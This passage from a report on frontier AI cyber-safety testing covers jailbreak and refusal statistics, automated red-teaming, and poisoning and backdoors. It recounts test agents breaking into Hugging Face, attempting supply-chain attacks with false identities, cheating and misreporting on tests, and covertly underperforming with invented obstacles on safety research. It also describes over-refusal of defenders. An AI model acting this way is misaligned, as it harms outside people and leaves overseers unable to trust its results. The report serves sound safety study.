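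Oathout and colleagues also recommend testing the model as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, because attackers now use models this way. Security experts then examine what the agent built. A grader without that background could easily overestimate or underestimate the threat, since a program can look dangerous and not work.

Developers use the severity grades to decide what to fix first. The fix may be further training, a new classifier or a change to the policy. Testers then repeat the attacks that worked, along with variations on them, because a fix that catches one disguise may miss a slightly different one. OpenAI calls this regression testing. When it tested Astra with old jailbreaks and systematic variations of known attacks, neither produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench.

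### Why refusing a defender counts as a failure

A test that counted only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Such a model would be useless to network defenders. According to Oathout and colleagues, defenders, developers and students make up the overwhelming majority of people who ask AI models for security help.

Defensive work often looks like an attack. Scale Labs points out that defenders scan their own systems for weaknesses, remove the footholds that intruders leave and take apart attackers' tools. To measure how often models refuse defenders' requests, it used 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American student contest. Real requests are a better test than invented ones here, because someone inventing an innocent prompt will probably make it sound more innocent than a hurried defender would.

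The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 80% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 8 malicious requests and about 100 legitimate ones, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Halving the false alarms would help defenders more than any gain in recall, but loosening the classifier to do so may let another attacker through.

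Refusals also do little to stop attackers who can ask a more permissive model the same question. Oathout and colleagues conclude that a leading model protects no one by refusing to explain port scanners, which are programs that find open connections on a network. Their argument is strong for such common knowledge, but weaker for help that only the best models can give, such as writing exploits for hardened software, because an attacker who is refused may not be able to get that help elsewhere.

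Scale tests for excessive refusal by writing four prompts on one topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model fails if it answers all four or refuses all four.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, says that firms must weigh the benefits their models bring to defenders. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked security advisers where its safeguards might hinder legitimate work. They answered that many kinds of research on software flaws should stay available when the user works on their own systems, on open-source code or in a lab, and when the result is defensive, such as a check that a patch works.

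Safeguards can also block a lot of legitimate security work. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that a flaw can be exploited, to decide which repairs are urgent. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92% under the looser ones reserved for vetted defenders. The standard safeguards therefore stop nearly all of this work, whoever asks for it. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's protections would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt tasks with no apparent connection to security.

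### Single questions and long conversations

In September 2026 Scale gave six models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, each written by a person and sent as a single message. A language model judged the answers, marking a violation when an answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

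Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and public bodies, so it has a commercial reason to publish large differences between models. Chance can't explain the differences, since the sampling error on 1,849 prompts is at most about two percentage points. The choice of prompts matters more, and an attacker who knew a model's weak spots would not spread their questions evenly. The closed models may also have had classifiers in front of them, in which case the results reflect several layers of protection combined.

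The design also falls short of Scale's own advice to judge whole conversations and test models as agents. It tests single messages, so it misses attacks that build up gradually over several messages.

Researchers at the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. They sent about 30,000 single prompts, then made nearly 7,000 attacks in conversations where the attacker could react to a refusal by rephrasing, adopting a persona or escalating step by step. The prompts covered harmful content in general, including hate speech and profanity, so the results measure how well models resist persistent attackers but are only indirect evidence about cyber misuse.

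| Model | Attacks that succeeded, single prompt | Attacks that succeeded, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models | low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

Most models were more vulnerable to conversational attacks than to single prompts, but Amazon's three Nova models were less vulnerable. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational attack success rate of all 15 models, yet single-prompt tests alone would have ranked it well below models that were far easier to break in conversation. For more than half of the models, success rates in the two kinds of test differed by at least 15 percentage points. Conversational attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on.

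Cisco tested the models without the extra layers of protection that companies usually add. Amy Chang, who leads its AI security research, told Help Net Security that those layers reduce the risk without removing it.

### Automated attackers

People spend a lot of time carrying out conversational attacks and inventing new ones. OpenAI has automated part of this work with a model called GPT-Red, which MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* describes in detail.

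OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which began as a language model with no training as a hacker, by setting it against several other models. GPT-Red tried to make them misbehave while they tried to resist, and both sides improved over many rounds. The exercises imitated places where people use AI models, such as web browsers, email and code editors.

Most of this training concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a file. Unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user, a prompt injection usually comes from a third party and harms the user. The two are closely related for a tester because in both, a piece of text gets a model to break its rules.

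OpenAI reran a 2025 experiment in which human red-teamers had attacked an early version of GPT-5, and GPT-Red found more successful attacks than they had. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, said it is extremely persistent in pursuing an attack once it has discovered one. GPT-Red also found a way to plant false information in another model's working notes. OpenAI's researchers had not seen this attack before, although an outside team reported a very similar one at about the same time.

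GPT-Red is poor at attacks that depend on a back-and-forth conversation, the kind that Cisco's testers used successfully against many models. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and asks it for every variation.

More than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5, released in August 2025, but fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. Part of that drop came from OpenAI training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. To find out whether a model's defences work against new attackers, testers need an attacker that the model wasn't trained against.

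Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts that OpenAI used to test Astra's refusals. Half of each part of the set came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of training. On the cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused to give unsafe help 91.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9 to 64.1).

Those intervals understate the uncertainty about the size of the improvement. OpenAI had the prompts written to defeat its earlier models, which partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, and prompts written to defeat Astra would probably lower its score too. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too many requests. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the same prompts, but OpenAI noted that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests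 as well.

### What an 8.5% failure rate means for a persistent attacker

Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. That looks small, but an attacker can try again. Suppose that every attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and that no attempt affects any other. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.915 multiplied by itself ten times:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.41 = 0.59

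Ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time, and 26 attempts would bring the chance to about 90%.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The 8.5% is an average over many different prompts. If some of those prompts always worked and the others never did, an attacker who sent the same one ten times would have only an 8.5% chance, while someone who tried ten different prompts would do much better. Attackers also learn from refusals, so a tenth attempt may be much stronger than the first. Once somebody shares a method that works, everyone else's first attempt is likely to succeed until the developer fixes the problem.

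In another test, OpenAI directly measures how well a model withstands a persistent attacker that converses with it and adapts to its answers. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them. Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

The refusal test covered the model alone, without the classifiers and account checks that protect it in use. For a rough idea of what a second layer could add, suppose that a classifier stopped 80.6% of the harmful answers that got past the model, the recall OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6's monitoring. Only 19.4% of them would get out:

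0.085 × 0.194 ≈ 0.016

An attempt would then succeed about 1.6% of the time, and ten attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the two layers as independent, but a disguise good enough to fool the model may also fool the classifier. Developers try to make the layers fail on different attacks. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. A sound test therefore runs the attacks that beat the model against the classifiers, rather than assuming the classifiers will catch them at their average rate.

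Account monitoring means that each attempt puts the attacker's account at risk. If the classifier detected 80.6% of attempts, again assuming independence, the chance of five in a row going undetected would be about 0.03%. The attacker would usually have to change accounts long before the tenth try. Opening new accounts takes time and money, though perhaps a trivial amount for a state intelligence service. A jailbreak that the classifier consistently misses would avoid this check altogether.

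### The effort needed for a universal jailbreak

An attack on a computer system takes many steps, so a single forbidden answer is seldom enough. OpenAI estimates that serious cyber help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed a new jailbreak, and each jailbreak worked 90% of the time, an attack that took 50 exchanges would avoid being blocked only about 0.5% of the time. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so the attacker does not need a new one for each exchange. This is why OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task.

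OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 with automated methods, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or about 80 years on one chip. It then checked whether a jailbroken model could still do skilled work, because disguising a request can confuse a model so much that its help is worthless. With the safeguards kept from blocking anything, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym security tasks under the best jailbreak, nearly the same as the 83.6% that GPT-5.6 Sol solved without one.

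With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% of tasks under the same jailbreak. OpenAI then improved its safeguards, and the figure fell to zero. Most of the protection evidently came from the layers around the model, since the model's own refusals barely hindered this attack. The zero result covers only this attack, which OpenAI had just fixed its system to stop.

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the increase does not show that safeguards against cyber misuse improved. UK AISI found that jailbreaks in other subjects were often much easier to find, even in the same model.

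The 10-minute result also depended on a publicly known weakness, while the testers had to invent a new method for the second system. Part of the 40-fold rise may therefore reflect a developer fixing that weakness, which is worthwhile but different from strengthening the safeguards in general.

The testers succeeded in both cases and have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. They attribute the differences between systems mainly to how much effort a developer puts into defence. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so developers can't count on safeguards improving as models become more capable.

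In a more recent test of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not confirm that the final changes worked. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven in the biology test, because the models and requests were different.

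AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the system after each one. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could read the reasoning of the safety model that judged their requests, see the exact wording of the policy and watch the classifiers' decisions as they happened. An outsider would probably need much longer. Still, each repair dealt with the jailbreaks AISI had reported but did not prevent new ones, and AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

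OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special version of the Astra system that showed the stage at which it had blocked a request. OpenAI rated any jailbreak they found by how much forbidden help it unlocked and how much it reduced the model's ability. None of the four found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own team, which could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them and is still testing whether adapted versions get through. It is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

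## Can the results be trusted, and can the tests be contained?

Every test described so far depends on the model attempting the task as set and acting only inside the test. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI and at AISI went beyond their tasks and acted against real organisations while looking for a way to finish a hard task. This behaviour can both cause harm outside a test and make its results unreliable.

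### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the academic exploit-writing test, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and away from OpenAI's other systems, but they could reach one shared internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to that service.

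During training in May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May some agents had used it to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed. In late June agents running ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call linked the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weakness and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

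Within two days, agents got back onto the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. Several guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they used publicly available login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories.

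Hugging Face caught the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in, without knowing which model was behind it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI therefore learned that its agents were involved, through an alert about a different attack.

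OpenAI had left out all the protections that its public products have, including the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky commands. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and software of its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. This is reassuring for ordinary customers but doesn't help testers much, because they remove those protections on purpose.

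The test also encouraged the behaviour. ExploitGym included 198 tasks, about 22% of the set, that no model had solved, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI gave them a larger reasoning budget. The earlier advice to give models more time, so as not to underestimate them, therefore has a drawback, because an agent that runs out of legitimate ideas has more time to try illegitimate ones.

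OpenAI shut down the research model and paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It then put high-risk workloads in stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network control, and began monitoring the reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

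OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing about the attack. When a warning arrived in June, staff let the test continue, so the rule about pausing tests probably matters at least as much as the better detector.

### AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

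AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, but it had meant the agents to attack only the simulated network.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change.

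Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left hidden instructions where they expected other AI coding tools to read them. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment, which kept it from doing damage. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were vigilant.

The activity had started on 25 July, so it ran for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. The team stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

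The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of its 35 runs (3%), which leaves nine of 43 runs (about 21%) for Mythos 5. It would be a mistake to treat these as stable rates for the two models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public notes, accounts and files it left. Runs that share material in this way are not independent trials, so open internet access can also make a capability test's statistics less reliable.

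AISI gives several causes for the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. The agents also lacked a clear rule about using the internet. According to OpenAI's account of the AISI tests, the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how agents were allowed to use their open connection. AISI had thought such rules unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

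AISI had already had a warning in an earlier test, which it had accidentally made impossible. A model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI published that case on 21 July, four days before the agents began acting on the live internet. It tightened its systems after the earlier case, but admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

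AISI now plans to restrict network access within its cyber ranges, monitor tests live with a system that can block actions, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Such restrictions may lower scores. AISI's later Zero Energy tests gave models no internet access, and AISI thought this had held them back. Testers have to choose how much realism to give up for containment, and after July they have good reason to give up more.

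Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and that some of the July attempts on outside systems had succeeded.

### Cheating makes a model look more capable

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find the answers to a test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In AISI's cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the flag.

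AISI used a language model to read the transcripts and mark attempts to cheat, then checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand. All five models it tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The monitor misses some attempts, so AISI treats its figures as minimums. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

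Training can reward cheating. In one case that OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident, an agent had to recreate a hidden program. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward for a perfect answer. The reward made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind its research model, mostly in milder forms such as finding answers on public websites.

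Successful cheating inflates a capability estimate. If a model can exploit 40 flaws out of 100 and obtains 10 more flags by other means, a scorer that only checks flags will report 50%. The estimate is also inflated when a model remembers a published flaw, as Astra did on ExploitBench. Testers can therefore safely treat a result as a lower bound on capability only when they have ruled out shortcuts.

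Marking every cheating run as a failure can lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability. An agent that used half its budget looking for a shortcut might have solved the task honestly with its full budget. A shortcut may also demonstrate a dangerous ability that the test was not designed to measure. For example, OpenAI's research model helped to compromise a real company while cheating on ExploitGym, so its score would be a poor guide to its capabilities.

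Testers can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. OpenAI found agents tampering with their outputs to persuade an automated grader that they had solved a task properly, although the graders and monitors still received the full logs. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of its published results. Manual review takes time, which testers often lack before a release. AISI cites an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluation group, as one that cheating significantly affected.

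### Covert underperformance makes a model look less capable

A model can also do less than it can without saying so. OpenAI described this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). In August, its researchers had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions, adding unnecessary preliminary steps and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models stalled for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

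OpenAI tested this suspicion with pairs of coding tasks whose code was technically identical. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

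Open refusals explain little of this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the gap after OpenAI removed different groups of runs:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

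The last row is the most informative, but it does not prove that doubt caused the poor work, because OpenAI may have removed the harder or more sensitive tasks along with the doubtful runs. Other evidence also suggests that doubt played a part. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. He treats the finding as a fundamental form of misalignment. Several researchers he quotes take a milder view, that the model grew uneasy about work that resembles misuse and failed to say so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, but it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

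The mild reading is still bad news for cyber testers. Writing exploits and training models to evade monitors are the sort of work that arouses such doubts, and a capability test consists largely of that work. Switching off the external classifiers does nothing about a reluctance that is part of the model. If Astra's shortfall carried over in full to a cyber test, a true success rate of 50% would appear as:

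50% × (10 ÷ 16) ≈ 31%

OpenAI did not measure this, and the real effect could be much smaller. Astra's perfect scores on some cyber tests show that it does not always hold back.

Covert underperformance, which makes a tested model look less capable, can also make another model's safeguards look stronger if the underperforming model is helping the testers. Red teams increasingly use models to write attacks, build tests and sort results. OpenAI found cases in which Astra dropped some samples from a safety evaluation, or narrowed an analysis of exploits, without telling the researcher. A red team that relied on such work could find too few jailbreaks and overestimate the safeguard.

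Cheating and underperformance can also cancel out in the score. Suppose a model can solve 50 tasks out of 100, but holds back on 10 of them and cheats to get the flags on 10 others that it can't solve. Its score of 50% is correct overall, but the testers will misjudge its ability on nearly every kind of task where it held back or cheated. They need to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

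It is becoming harder to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model can underperform without detection when testers instruct it to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra also followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure what Astra can do on request, so they are weak evidence about what it does unprompted. They do show that an absence of suspicious reasoning is less reassuring than it was for the previous model.

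### Does Astra stay within its task?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to find out whether a model would repeat that behaviour. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a honeypot, a decoy planted to see whether anyone attacks it. The decoy was a second flag in the infrastructure around the task. To take it, the model had to carry out a real attack on a system it had no permission to touch, but this was easier than the assigned task. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products.

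GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs according to the system card, 56% according to OpenAI's pre-release announcement, and 48% according to the launch announcement, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra never attacked the decoy. It solved the assigned task honestly 1.3% of the time and otherwise failed without cheating. The differences between the GPT-5.6 Sol figures are too small to alter the comparison.

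AISI built its test around its own incident. It simulated a difficult cyber evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models played the part of the network, the websites and the people, so Astra could not reach anything real. Astra wrote malicious contributions to simulated open-source projects, invented identities and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. The results of the two tests point in opposite directions:

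| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot: attacked the decoy | 0% | 55.4% |
| AISI's simulation: completed a supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The second row comes from Financial Express, which also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0% in a smaller set of runs. OpenAI's system card gives a lower rate for Astra, 12% (60 of 499 runs). The two Astra rates probably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so the comparison between models is more reliable than either rate.

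The wording of the rules accounts for much of this behaviour. The 60 attacks happened when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. This is the best evidence about the cause, because AISI changed the wording within one experiment. It also means that testers can easily prevent much of this behaviour. Astra's conduct was still not acceptable, because the model often discussed the scope of its task and went ahead anyway. In 27% of cases it did so after asking for permission and receiving only automated messages.

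Differences in ability may also explain some of the reversal. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model that was just as willing would complete fewer of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% could therefore be low partly because some of its attempts failed. GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough for the honeypot, so its willingness was easier to see there.

OpenAI's training may also have prevented misbehaviour in the honeypot more effectively than it would on the wider internet. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's results are hard to explain unless its developer suppressed one misbehaviour after another without fixing the cause. That goes too far, because the effect of AISI's wording is another possible explanation. But the honeypot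 covered only two planted services, and OpenAI says that a result of zero there is limited evidence about other tasks. In another OpenAI test, which placed low-stakes barriers such as access errors in a model's way, Astra still tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. In AISI's simulation, it often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it rightly believes to be simulated, the 12% overstates the danger in real use. With a honeypot, suspicion could instead make the danger look smaller, because a model that recognises a trap has a reason to leave it alone. In the honeypot test, OpenAI found that Astra's remarks about being tested mostly concerned whether the task was impossible. This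 makes such an effect less likely, though Astra does not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

AISI is running further experiments on this. It notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does little to protect real people. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-6.2 Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor.

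## How can a model be tampered with?

The misbehaviour in those tests arose in training that the developers ran themselves. A model can also misbehave because someone tampered with it. An intruder could do this at any stage from the collection of its training data to the moment a server loads the finished file.

### From public web pages to a running model

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web might get material into that collection, so an attacker needs no access to the developer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public dataset of images and captions, would cost about $60. But the attacker can't control whether a developer collects the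 poisoned pages or keeps them after filtering.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated those odds for comments on web pages. They posted nothing on live sites, but took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and simulated the remaining steps. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the simulated poisoned comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used to build an open training dataset. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that any one page carries the poison into the training data:

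0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would therefore have to target about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could manage. The true chance is probably lower, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and moderators delete some comments. Graf and colleagues also found that automated adverts wouldn't work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers collect.

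After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, mostly private sets of examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Poisoning this data usually takes an insider, a stolen account or a dishonest supplier. Banerjee and Aarne think such attacks may succeed more often than attacks on public data, since an insider can study the filters and developers may vet their private data less strictly. Outsiders may still be able to poison the data when a developer trains on users' ratings, because a group of users could reward bad answers.

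Poisoning a small share of the fine-tuning data can compromise a model. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 10 poisoned examples each, 1% of the training set. The attack worked 38.8% of the time on average, and its success rate exceeded 70% in at least one set-up for 11 of the models. Scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the attack.

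A tampered model can also cause an untampered one to act harmfully. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech recognition models so that one person's voice triggered a hidden behaviour. They used two minutes of real recordings and some synthetic speech, and the behaviour activated on 90.2% of that person's clips in one widely used model. In another test, the tampered model inserted an instruction to transfer money into the transcript. Untampered AI agents that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

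After training ends, an intruder who can write to the developer's storage could change the weights directly, for instance by setting some to zero. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as a lesser threat because the sudden loss of quality would stand out against the developer's training records. They worry more that an attacker could train a compromised version elsewhere and replace the genuine file with it. The replacement may perform as well as the original, so the defence is to check the file's signature.

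The files that come with a model can also contain program code. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, warns in *Deepsht exposing the security risks of DeepSeek-R1* about a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets code supplied with a downloaded model run on the user's computer. An attacker could use that code to attack the computer without changing the model's weights, so the model could still answer every test question normally.

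### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Sabotage, which makes a model worse, takes more poison than a backdoor does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different shares of poison and compared each with a clean twin. They measured the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. It roughly followed a power law:

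Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If training responded smoothly to poison, a would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter, and a tiny amount would do almost nothing. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues show that exponents below 2 can arise when a model has to learn much of its task from rare examples. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, halving the poison would reduce the damage by only about 29%. It is still a hypothesis that large models learn this way.

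Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and it ranges from crude to subtle. A broad bias, such as favouring one government in every political answer, is at the crude end. Researchers have produced such biases, and evaluators can find them by asking enough political questions. Researchers have also demonstrated many backdoors, which are harder to find.

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes these models on two scales: how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty, and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. An ordinary backdoor is low on both scales because it has a fixed trigger and a fixed action.

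In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three open-weight models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). When a user held extreme views that would benefit one chosen politician, the models were meant to encourage that user to act on them. In all other conversations, they were meant to behave as normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, at every size, and in no more than 1% of matching conversations about other politicians.

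This took far more poison than a simple backdoor. Fewer than 1,000 poisoned examples were enough to implant a fixed trigger, whereas Lamerton and Roger showed the model poisoned examples about 48,000 times in the runs where they diluted the poison with ordinary conversations. Even in the most diluted run, poison made up about 3% of the training data, a share that an insider could arrange but someone posting comments on the web could not.

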